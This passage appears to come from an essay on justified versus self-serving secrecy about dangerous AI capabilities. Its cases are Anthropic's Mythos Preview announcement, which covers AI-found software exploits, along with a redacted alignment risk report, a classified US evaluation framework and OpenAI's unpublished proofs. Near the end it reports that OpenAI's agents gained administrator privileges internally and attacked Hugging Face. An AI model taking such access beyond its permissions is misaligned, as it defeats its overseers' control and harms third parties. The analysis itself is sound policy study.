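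Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was also the coordinator and would decide whether a leak was deliberate. The policy has another manager step in if Leahy is the suspect, but doesn't cover cases where Leahy keeps something secret that others think the public should know.

The policy is also inconsistent about honesty. If someone asks directly, employees should admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why. Yet the accompanying advice is to avoid implying that there is anything to hide, because this is usually easier and safer. Staff are also told to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, which makes theft harder but leaves investigators fewer records.

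Another developer could copy the access lists and outside advisers from Conjecture's policy, but it would need to add a way to decide when to warn people who could defend against a danger. Conjecture was worried about helping its competitors build AI faster, and its policy doesn't cover whether anyone outside the company needs a warning.

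## A worked case: the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had to decide how much to make public about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had trained that could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. In this case, outsiders did need a warning.

### The leak and the launch

Anthropic did not choose when the news came out. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. In one of them, a draft blog post, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond, and planned to give some organisations early access so they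 could strengthen their software first. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing such a model. In a statement to Fortune (2026), it played down the files as early drafts that did not involve its AI systems or customer data.

The official announcement followed twelve days later, on 7 April. Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. Under a programme also called Project Glasswing, it would give access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within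 90 days.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published figures the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues withheld their details.

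| | Public after the leak on 26 March | Added on 7 April | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A new model with advanced hacking ability | Serious flaws in every major operating system and browser | The names of most affected programs |
| Strength | "Far ahead" of other models | Success counts, costs and comparisons with Opus 4.6 | Full results for flaws not yet fixed |
| Method | Nothing | An outline of the search, and accounts of some fixed flaws | Details of over 99% of the flaws |
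| Access | A few early customers | About 50 organisations | The model itself, for everyone else |

The announcement mainly added information about how strong the capability was. Specialists already knew that AI models could find software flaws. In February, OpenAI had classified a model as "high capability" for cybersecurity, and Opus 4.6 had found previously unknown flaws in working software. For specialists, the launch mainly drew attention to a known ability, though the jump from 2 to 181 was new.

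Anthropic's decision on access was more unusual. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, but according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, for a model it was not releasing commercially.

### Objections to the announcement

The announcement gave attackers evidence that searching for flaws would succeed at little cost. A thousand searches of one operating system had cost under $20,000 and found dozens of flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The announcement may also have shown attackers where to look, but that would have helped them less, because it named every major operating system and browser, and attackers start with those anyway.

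Carlini and colleagues also told defenders that models already on sale could probably find many hundreds of flaws in software that nobody had checked with them. Attackers could follow the same advice. This advice was probably the most useful part of the post for both sides, and defenders outside Glasswing had little else to act on.

Attackers could do less with Opus 4.6 than defenders could, because it was good at finding flaws but almost never turned them into attacks by itself. An attacker using it against a hard target still needed an expert to write the attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists Mythos Preview's ability to write such attacks as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

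A second complaint is that the launch was marketing. *Cartel or Not?*, a critic's post on the flyingpenguin blog, contrasts Anthropic with AISLE, which found 12 previously unknown flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL and published its methods and results. Anthropic did have a commercial interest in the launch. Once the credits ran out, Glasswing members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The leaked files also included plans for a retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude features.

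Refusing to sell the model to everyone else cost Anthropic revenue, which counts against the complaint. The loss may have been small, since the leaked draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. But a company can profit from a true claim, so the commercial motive is a reason to check the claim, not to reject it.

SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a consultancy's review, concluded at the end of April that outsiders could test the strongest claims only in part, because so many findings were still confidential. Carlini and colleagues had conceded this and offered a partial remedy. For some of the withheld flaws and attacks, they published a hash, a short string computed from a document. Changing even one character of the document would change the string, so when Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm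 that the company had written it by April. Until then, a reader can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious, or even real. Anthropic therefore set itself a deadline to release each document, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw.

Outside tests supported the claim but also showed its limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

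The count of serious flaws also fell when people checked it. In April, contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 91% were real, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. At that rate, more than a third of the open-source flaws that the model counted as serious would not be, but thousands still would.

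Critics also thought Anthropic had included too few defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, described access as limited to a few major technology companies. Anthropic largely accepted the point in June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented power, water and healthcare, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best tools.

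A water company that buys its software needs the fix more than access to the model. For the suppliers who write that software, however, eight weeks was a long time to wait for access. Admitting more organisations sooner would also have made misuse more likely. SingerLewak mentions a report, made within about three weeks of the launch, that someone had gained unauthorised access to the model through an outside vendor.

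### What silence could still have achieved

Anthropic's main reason for announcing the model was that defenders had little time. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, and in June it guessed that many would do so within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By then, software makers would have to find and fix flaws much faster, and their customers would have to install the fixes much faster too. Anthropic said it withheld the model itself because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

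By 7 April, Anthropic could no longer hide by staying silent that the model existed or that the company thought it dangerous. It could have refused to say more and run Glasswing in private. But if 50 organisations had each told 20 people, and each person had a 1% chance a year of revealing the programme, the programme would have had only a 43% chance of staying secret for a month.

The fixes would also have revealed the model's capability. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anyone who follows software updates would have noticed, as Flerov noticed the missing physics papers. Each fix also points attackers to the flaw it repairs. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) calls a patch a roadmap for this reason, and much of the real damage comes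 from attacks on machines whose owners haven't installed it.

So further silence would mostly have withheld the success counts, the costs and the company's authority, perhaps for a few weeks. More realistically, Anthropic could have announced Glasswing and told everyone to hurry, but left out the numbers. That would have given attackers less reason to start, but it would also have strengthened the suspicion that the announcement was marketing. A hospital's head of security might have struggled to get money to address a danger that Anthropic described only as serious. Anthropic seems to have had good reason to publish the comparison with Opus 4.6, but less reason to publish the cost of a search, which defenders could have learned by running one.

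### Fixes and rivals

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The model made flaws so easy to find that repairing them became the slow part. Maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Across all severities, they had fixed 97 of 1,596, according to a company dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

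These figures come from early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get, and Anthropic thinks it missed some fixes that were released without a public notice. Still, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Giving the model to more partners would not have helped them much. While the fixes were pending, Anthropic held descriptions of a great many flaws, two months after it had accidentally left thousands of its own files open to the public.

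It is harder to say when rivals caught up. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. The models mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, so the incidents don't show that the other companies' models had matched Mythos Preview.

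By December the best models had clearly surpassed Mythos Preview on at least one kind of test. In May, Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. The institute then built a harder simulation, and two models had solved its hardest by 1 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

If open-weight models trail by the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured in cybersecurity, they would catch up with Mythos Preview between early October and early November, counting from its launch. They could take longer, since Mythos Preview was not a public model. Anthropic itself widened access on 6 October, when it began offering its strongest models, including the newer Mythos 5.1, to qualifying security professionals in three tiers.

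### The autumn attacks

For months after the announcement, the warnings seemed to reach defenders more than attackers. Martin reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in October, and that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

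Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel" and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

These statements can all be true, although this one seems to conflict with the earlier ones. If criminals switch from older tools to AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even if the total does not. The agency may also have become better at recognising such attacks, since it says the tools are noisy and easy to detect. Or the reports may have taken a few weeks to reach it.

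The agency attributed this to attackers combining free hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It singled out Artex, a program that lets a language model carry out many of the steps of a break-in. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the program was released in July and was being misused by August. Attackers mostly ran it on cheap Chinese models. They stole the details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and by compromising a backup service they gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

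Most of these attackers, then, used ordinary models instead of waiting for one like Mythos Preview. They targeted neglected weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs.

### Why the timing proves little

The rise began in September, about five months after the April announcement. In between, open models improved, and in June the Five Eyes alliance of intelligence agencies publicly warned that AI would transform hacking within months, which was as authoritative a pointer as Anthropic's. Artex, a free tool, came out a few weeks before the rise. Any of these could have caused the rise without Mythos Preview, and the release of Artex fits the timing better than the announcement does.

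The history of Artex shows how easily the order of events can mislead. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Copies were already circulating and use was already growing before then, so the timing alone doesn't show that the withdrawal spread the tool, though the publicity may have helped. Some of the panels also belonged to researchers.

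The lack of novelty doesn't clear Anthropic either. It suggests the attackers probably weren't exploiting new flaws of the kind the model found. But the announcement could still have persuaded people in April to try AI at all, and they might well have begun with a cheap model and an old weakness. To test this, we'd need to know what would have happened without the announcement, or at least what the attackers had read.

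### Running the estimate

The same multiplication as before can show how much these doubts matter. Here it compares making the announcement with saying nothing more after the leak, over the eight months from April to early December. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able actors | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Rise in chance of trying | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 3 points |
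| Chance of success | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Rediscovery time | 2 weeks | 2 months | 6 months |
| **Added successful attacks** | **0.006** | **2.5** | **about 200** |
| Extra fixes the announcement prompted | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a fix prevents a successful attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| **Prevented attacks** | **0.1** | **5** | **200** |

The table counts as extra fixes only those that people outside Glasswing made because they heard the news. This excludes nearly everything Glasswing members did, such as Mozilla's 271 repairs, because Anthropic could have given them the model in private. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many organisations to check their own code with public models, but it doesn't say how many. The closest available figure is for customers of Anthropic's new scanning product, who fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though many of them might have done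 so anyway.

The middle inputs imply that the announcement prevented two or three more attacks than it added. Combining the high estimate of harm with the low estimate of benefit gives about 200 additional attacks, and the opposite combination gives about 200 fewer. The estimate therefore can't establish whether the announcement helped. The attack statistics don't rule out the worst case either, because 200 extra successful attacks would be too few to notice among the world's cyberattacks.

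The top of the harm range is nevertheless hard to believe. It assumes that without the announcement attackers would not have noticed the possibility until October, although Fortune had reported it in March and the Five Eyes alliance publicised the wider danger in June. If attackers would have noticed by early June, the high figure drops from about 200 to 68. (This assumes that the alliance would have issued its warning anyway. If Mythos Preview prompted the warning, silence might have delayed that as well.)

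The count also weights every attack equally, but one intrusion into a backup provider can expose thousands of customers. A single fix at such a provider could prevent more harm than hundreds elsewhere, so who acted on the announcement matters as much as how many did.

AI companies already hold records that could narrow the range considerably, because they show when accounts began asking models to hunt for flaws. A jump in the days after 26 March would suggest that the leak prompted it, a jump after 7 April would suggest the announcement did, and a jump in August would suggest Artex did. Open-weight models have no such central record, so investigators would also need attackers' messages and seized computers, like the one that held Zawahiri's memo. Dated counts of fixes by organisations outside Glasswing would show whether defenders responded to the news or only to having access to the model.

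The developer of Artex could supply another piece of missing evidence by explaining what prompted the tool. If it was the news about Mythos Preview, the announcement contributed to some of the autumn attacks, even if the attackers had never heard of the model.

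## Telling a justified silence from an excuse

Anthropic published enough about Mythos Preview for outsiders to argue over the announcement. When a company says only that something is too dangerous to publish, outsiders have much less evidence to judge by, because the company also withholds the evidence of the danger. They may not be able to tell whether its silence is justified or an excuse.

### Why the argument is easy to abuse

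When a company says it is withholding a test result to protect the public, hardly anyone can contradict it, because proving the claim would mean revealing the information it considers dangerous. If the company instead blamed a late product on a chip shortage, its suppliers could contradict it.

Waiting doesn't help much either. If nothing bad happens, that fits both the company's claim that its silence worked and a critic's claim that there was never any danger. Suppose an outsider thinks the danger is as likely to be real as not, and that a real danger would lead to an attack in 2% of years even if the company kept quiet. After a year without an attack, the outsider should lower their estimate that the danger is real from 50% to 49.5%. Ten such years would lower it only to about 45%.

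The term "information hazard" is also broad enough to cover self-interested secrecy. Bostrom's catalogue includes embarrassment and the risk that a rival firm will obtain a company's intellectual property. He also notes that a criminal faces an information hazard if the police might learn where he is. A company can therefore truthfully call a result an information hazard when it means only that publishing it would hurt sales, so it helps to ask who would be harmed.

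The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy rewards insiders. At an AI company, for example, an employee who has seen a dangerous result can tell any critic "you would agree if you had seen it", and the critic has no answer. That makes access valuable, and someone who wants to keep it has a reason not to argue for publication. Insiders' mistakes also stay hidden, because the people most likely to notice them can't see the results. Bostrom himself warned that limits on information have often served special interests.

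A company with a motive to stay silent may still be hiding a real hazard. Suppose 20% of test results are dangerous to publish, and a company with nothing to gain from silence withholds 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. A result it withholds has a 69% chance of being dangerous. A company with a lot to gain from silence might withhold the same 90% of dangerous results but 60% of the harmless ones, which lowers the chance to 27%. Its silence is much weaker evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety, since 27% is still above the original 20%. A critic who finds such a motive therefore has a reason to ask for better evidence.

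### Six tests

An outsider can't judge the secret itself, but can ask questions that a company could answer without giving the secret away.

| What to ask for | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| A route from the words to the harm | Who could act on the information, what they lack now, and what it would give them | "It could be misused" |
| An estimate of when others would notice anyway | A range with reasons, such as 6 to 12 months because rivals are training similar models | No estimate, or one that changes with the audience |
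| The same rule for flattering and embarrassing capabilities | The company has withheld results it would have liked to advertise, and published failures | Triumphs come out at once, while failures turn out to be hazardous |
| An outsider who has seen the full version | A named person or body, free to say publicly that the company is wrong | Only employees, or reviewers whom the company can silence |
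| An end date or condition | A date, or an event that outsiders can observe | "When it is safe" |
| A record of past predictions | Predictions written down in advance and compared with events | No predictions, or only the ones that came true |

A company can explain how harm could occur without revealing the method. For the cryptographic flaws of December 2026, it could say in one sentence that an attacker who knew which algorithm was weak could look for the flaw before everyone had replaced it. If even that explanation is dangerous to publish, the company can give it only to the outside reviewer.

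Asking a developer how long others would take to rediscover a capability can expose contradictions. Developers often argue that they must move fast because rivals are only months behind. A developer that tells investors this can't credibly tell the public that its silence will keep a capability from those rivals for years.

The rule about flattering and embarrassing results is the hardest to check, because only someone with access to the withheld results can compare them with the published ones. Suppose a reviewer finds 40 equally hazardous results, 20 flattering and 20 embarrassing, and the company has published 15 of the flattering ones but 5 of the embarrassing ones. If the company had ignored how the results made it look, a gap that large in its favour would arise by chance about once in 500 times. The reviewer could publish the counts without describing any of the results, though the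 company might dispute which results were equally hazardous.

Predictions of harm are hardest to check while a silence lasts. Suppose a company gave each of ten withheld results a 30% chance of causing serious harm if it got out, and all ten later leaked without causing any. If the risks were independent, the chance of this under the company's estimates was about 3%, so it probably overestimated the danger. The company could fairly reply that defenders had used the delay to prepare, but it would then need to show what they did.

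A company can fail several of these tests and still be right about the danger, especially if it found the problem only recently, but outsiders then have little reason to take its word. Often the best remedy is to show the material to an independent reviewer, which is much less risky than publishing it.

### Anthropic's redacted risk report

On the day it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on whether the model might cause harm by acting on its own. Anthropic says it removed some of the text because publishing it would either increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit".

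Anthropic's admission of the commercial reason counts in its favour, since a company looking for an excuse could have attributed every cut to the risk of misuse. But Anthropic also decides how much public benefit would justify revealing a trade secret, and it stands to lose if it reveals one.

At least one commercial redaction affects the safety argument itself. Anthropic argues that its earlier models showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals in heavy use, and that it developed Mythos Preview similarly enough for this to offer some reassurance. It gives this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability was larger than between previous releases. Where the similarity is discussed, a footnote says that Anthropic removed some content to protect intellectual property. The same footnote marks a discussion of models that Anthropic deliberately tried to make misbehave. The missing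 text may be trivial, but a reader can't tell whether it would weaken the argument.

Anthropic said that its internal stress-testing team and its wider technical staff could read the full text, as would some external reviewers, and that it would ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a good arrangement because these reviewers can tell whether a redaction is justified or an excuse. In April, though, Anthropic had only promised the external review. That review helps the public only if the reviewers can publish their conclusions, including any finding that a cut made for commercial reasons hid something important.

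The report contains a fair amount that embarrasses Anthropic. The company admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that its checks had not caught every faulty training task in time. It rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. These disclosures are decent evidence that it does not use redactions to remove everything unflattering. But Anthropic also judged that none of the errors posed a significant safety risk at this level of capability, so the disclosures are weaker evidence of how it would treat an error that did.

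Anthropic did worse on setting an end date. It set deadlines for releasing the software flaws it withheld that same day, but gave no date for restoring the redacted text when it explained the redactions to the risk report. Setting one would probably do Anthropic little harm, since a training secret from April 2026 may be worth very little two years later.

It is too early to judge the guess Anthropic made in June about when other developers would have similar models. The public record supports Anthropic's general rule for redactions, but it contains too little information to show whether Anthropic applied the rule properly to any particular passage.

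### The unpublished American framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models, which an executive order of 2 June had called for. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three sources then told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

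Some of the outline is public. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, describes a process in which companies can submit a model before release for up to 30 days of government review of its cybersecurity capabilities. Officials briefed the major AI companies on it at a closed meeting on 4 August.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the evaluation standards are classified. Classification suggests a national-security reason, but outsiders can't tell from it what harm publishing the standards would cause.

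A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and an attacker who knew what the tests missed could look for models with those abilities. This is a good reason to hide the questions and perhaps the scoring, but a much weaker reason to hide who makes the decision, what happens to a model that does badly, or whether a company can appeal. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers make a similar division between private test sets and general methods.

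People who can't read the framework may still be subject to it. The Center for AI Safety points out that the government had tried several times to restrict access to frontier models for national-security reasons, so a voluntary review might not stay voluntary. It also cites a report that the White House planned to extend the framework to open-weight models once they became capable enough. A small company with such a model would then have to prepare for a test it knew almost nothing about.

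People on both the left and the right objected to the secrecy. Senate Democrats asked for a detailed public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the framework in early September and allegations that the administration could be using it to hide corruption. Nobody outside the government can refute such an allegation while the text is secret, so the secrecy hurts the government even if the allegation is false.

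The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government then released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, which had sued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the release only "very partly" revealing.

On the public record up to mid-September, the framework does badly on most of the tests. The companies had seen it, but they can't serve as the independent outsider because the government would be evaluating them. A congressional committee or an inspector general with the right clearance could fill that role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's most consequential outputs on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence, and the same objection applies to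 the government's judgement of which models are safe. The government may still have a good reason for secrecy that it hasn't explained, but too little is public to say whether the classified standards should be classified.

### Biosecurity and vague rules

Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and some of its members work on preventing engineered pandemics. Several of them have complained that the community's caution about information hazards has become so vague that it blocks criticism.

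According to the complaints, even senior people disagree about what counts as hazardous, and newcomers can't easily learn what does. Asking whether an idea is safe to discuss may already reveal too much, and a senior colleague who explains why it isn't may make things worse. Many newcomers therefore defer to senior people without knowing their reasons, and keep to a few projects that everyone seems to regard as safe, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light.

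Silence about possible pandemics can make it harder to raise money for protective equipment. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost roughly $8 billion a year, before storage. Funders would want to know which pandemics would make respirators necessary and why cheaper measures would fail. Advocates who feel unable to describe those pandemics have to ask for the money on trust, and some people in the field say this has already made outsiders suspicious.

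The hazard is real, and some threats should certainly stay out of a public forum. But a vague rule can serve as an excuse even when everyone is honest. If people can't tell what the rule forbids, they will also avoid harmless subjects, such as the shelf life of a respirator or how to compare two strategies, and their seniors will hear less criticism than they should.

A grantmaker in the field replied to the complaints that much of the secrecy had nothing to do with hazards. Publishing takes time, can complicate relations with donors, and can cause public relations trouble, and the grantmaker thought these problems seemed easier to fix than the hazard problem. An organisation could record its reason each time it decides not to publish something. If most of the entries were "no time" or "might upset a donor", its members would know that little of their silence was protecting people from pathogens.

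The critics suggested a written manual on what is hazardous, a trusted person whom newcomers could ask, and a restricted forum for more sensitive discussion. A manual would give people a rule they could challenge. The forum could supply the independent reader if it admitted people who didn't already agree with the senior members. There is too little evidence to show how much good criticism the present habits have prevented. The complaints come from a few people, some of them anonymous, and criticisms that nobody wrote down are very hard to count.

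### OpenAI's unpublished proofs

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had many mathematical results it had not yet published. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, says that the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

OpenAI's main stated reason for holding discussions before publishing was that it wanted to work out how to inform mathematicians so that the field could prepare and adapt, not that the proofs were dangerous. It added that new mathematics can have many applications, which made responsible development important beyond mathematics. That may hint at a hazard, but it is too general to describe a route to any harm.

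Holding the results back also had a downside. A third-year doctoral student working on one of the solved problems would have wanted to know at once. Everyone in the field heard that "more than 100" problems had been solved, but without a list they couldn't tell whether theirs was one of them.

OpenAI did bring in outsiders. It approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, and they agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent group instead. The group, AGMAI, has nine members, takes no payment and publishes its recommendations, but has no power over any company's decisions. Martin Hairer, one of the members, gives the fullest account in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). He wrote that they had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public or whose advice they could seek, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". How much that exception matters depends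 on what OpenAI showed them in confidence.

The group's task was also narrow. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the group would not be responsible for advising on the pace of the company's internal progress in mathematics. The group could therefore help decide how OpenAI released its results, but not whether OpenAI should produce them so fast.

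The silence was short. OpenAI released the results on 6 October, 15 days after the announcement, as its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes, and said it had drawn on the group's advice. OpenAI says it began training the model on 28 August, so it can't have held any of that model's results for more than 39 days. It would have been better to announce an end date in advance, but few silences in this field have ended so quickly.

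OpenAI also published the number of problems the model had tried, which was less flattering. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems. That is roughly 9%, well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, though the two rates may cover different sets of problems. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The company released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Such material could help rivals, so withholding the rest may protect trade secrets more than it protects the public.

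OpenAI's handling of a security failure, which it had no wish to advertise, is a useful comparison with its handling of the Navier–Stokes proof, which it announced about a week after starting work on it. On 4 July an outage alerted the company that its AI agents had gained administrator privileges in internal systems. OpenAI researchers gave a public account 32 days later, on 5 August, according to the Center for AI Safety, by which time the agents had gone on to attack Hugging Face. The longer delay could be justified, even though it looks bad, because an investigation takes longer to finish than a computer-checked proof takes to post, and early details of a security hole can help other attackers. Two cases aren't enough to show that OpenAI treats good news and bad news by different rules.

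OpenAI's delay in releasing the proofs it eventually published looks much more like a reasonable pause than an excuse. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI withheld other results, because it did not say in October whether the release was complete, and the public can't tell whether it already had any of the cryptographic findings it disclosed in December. If it did, announcing that it had withheld a few results as dangerous would itself have told others there was something to find, but it could have shown the results to an independent cryptographer and let that person say whether the reason for withholding them was sound.
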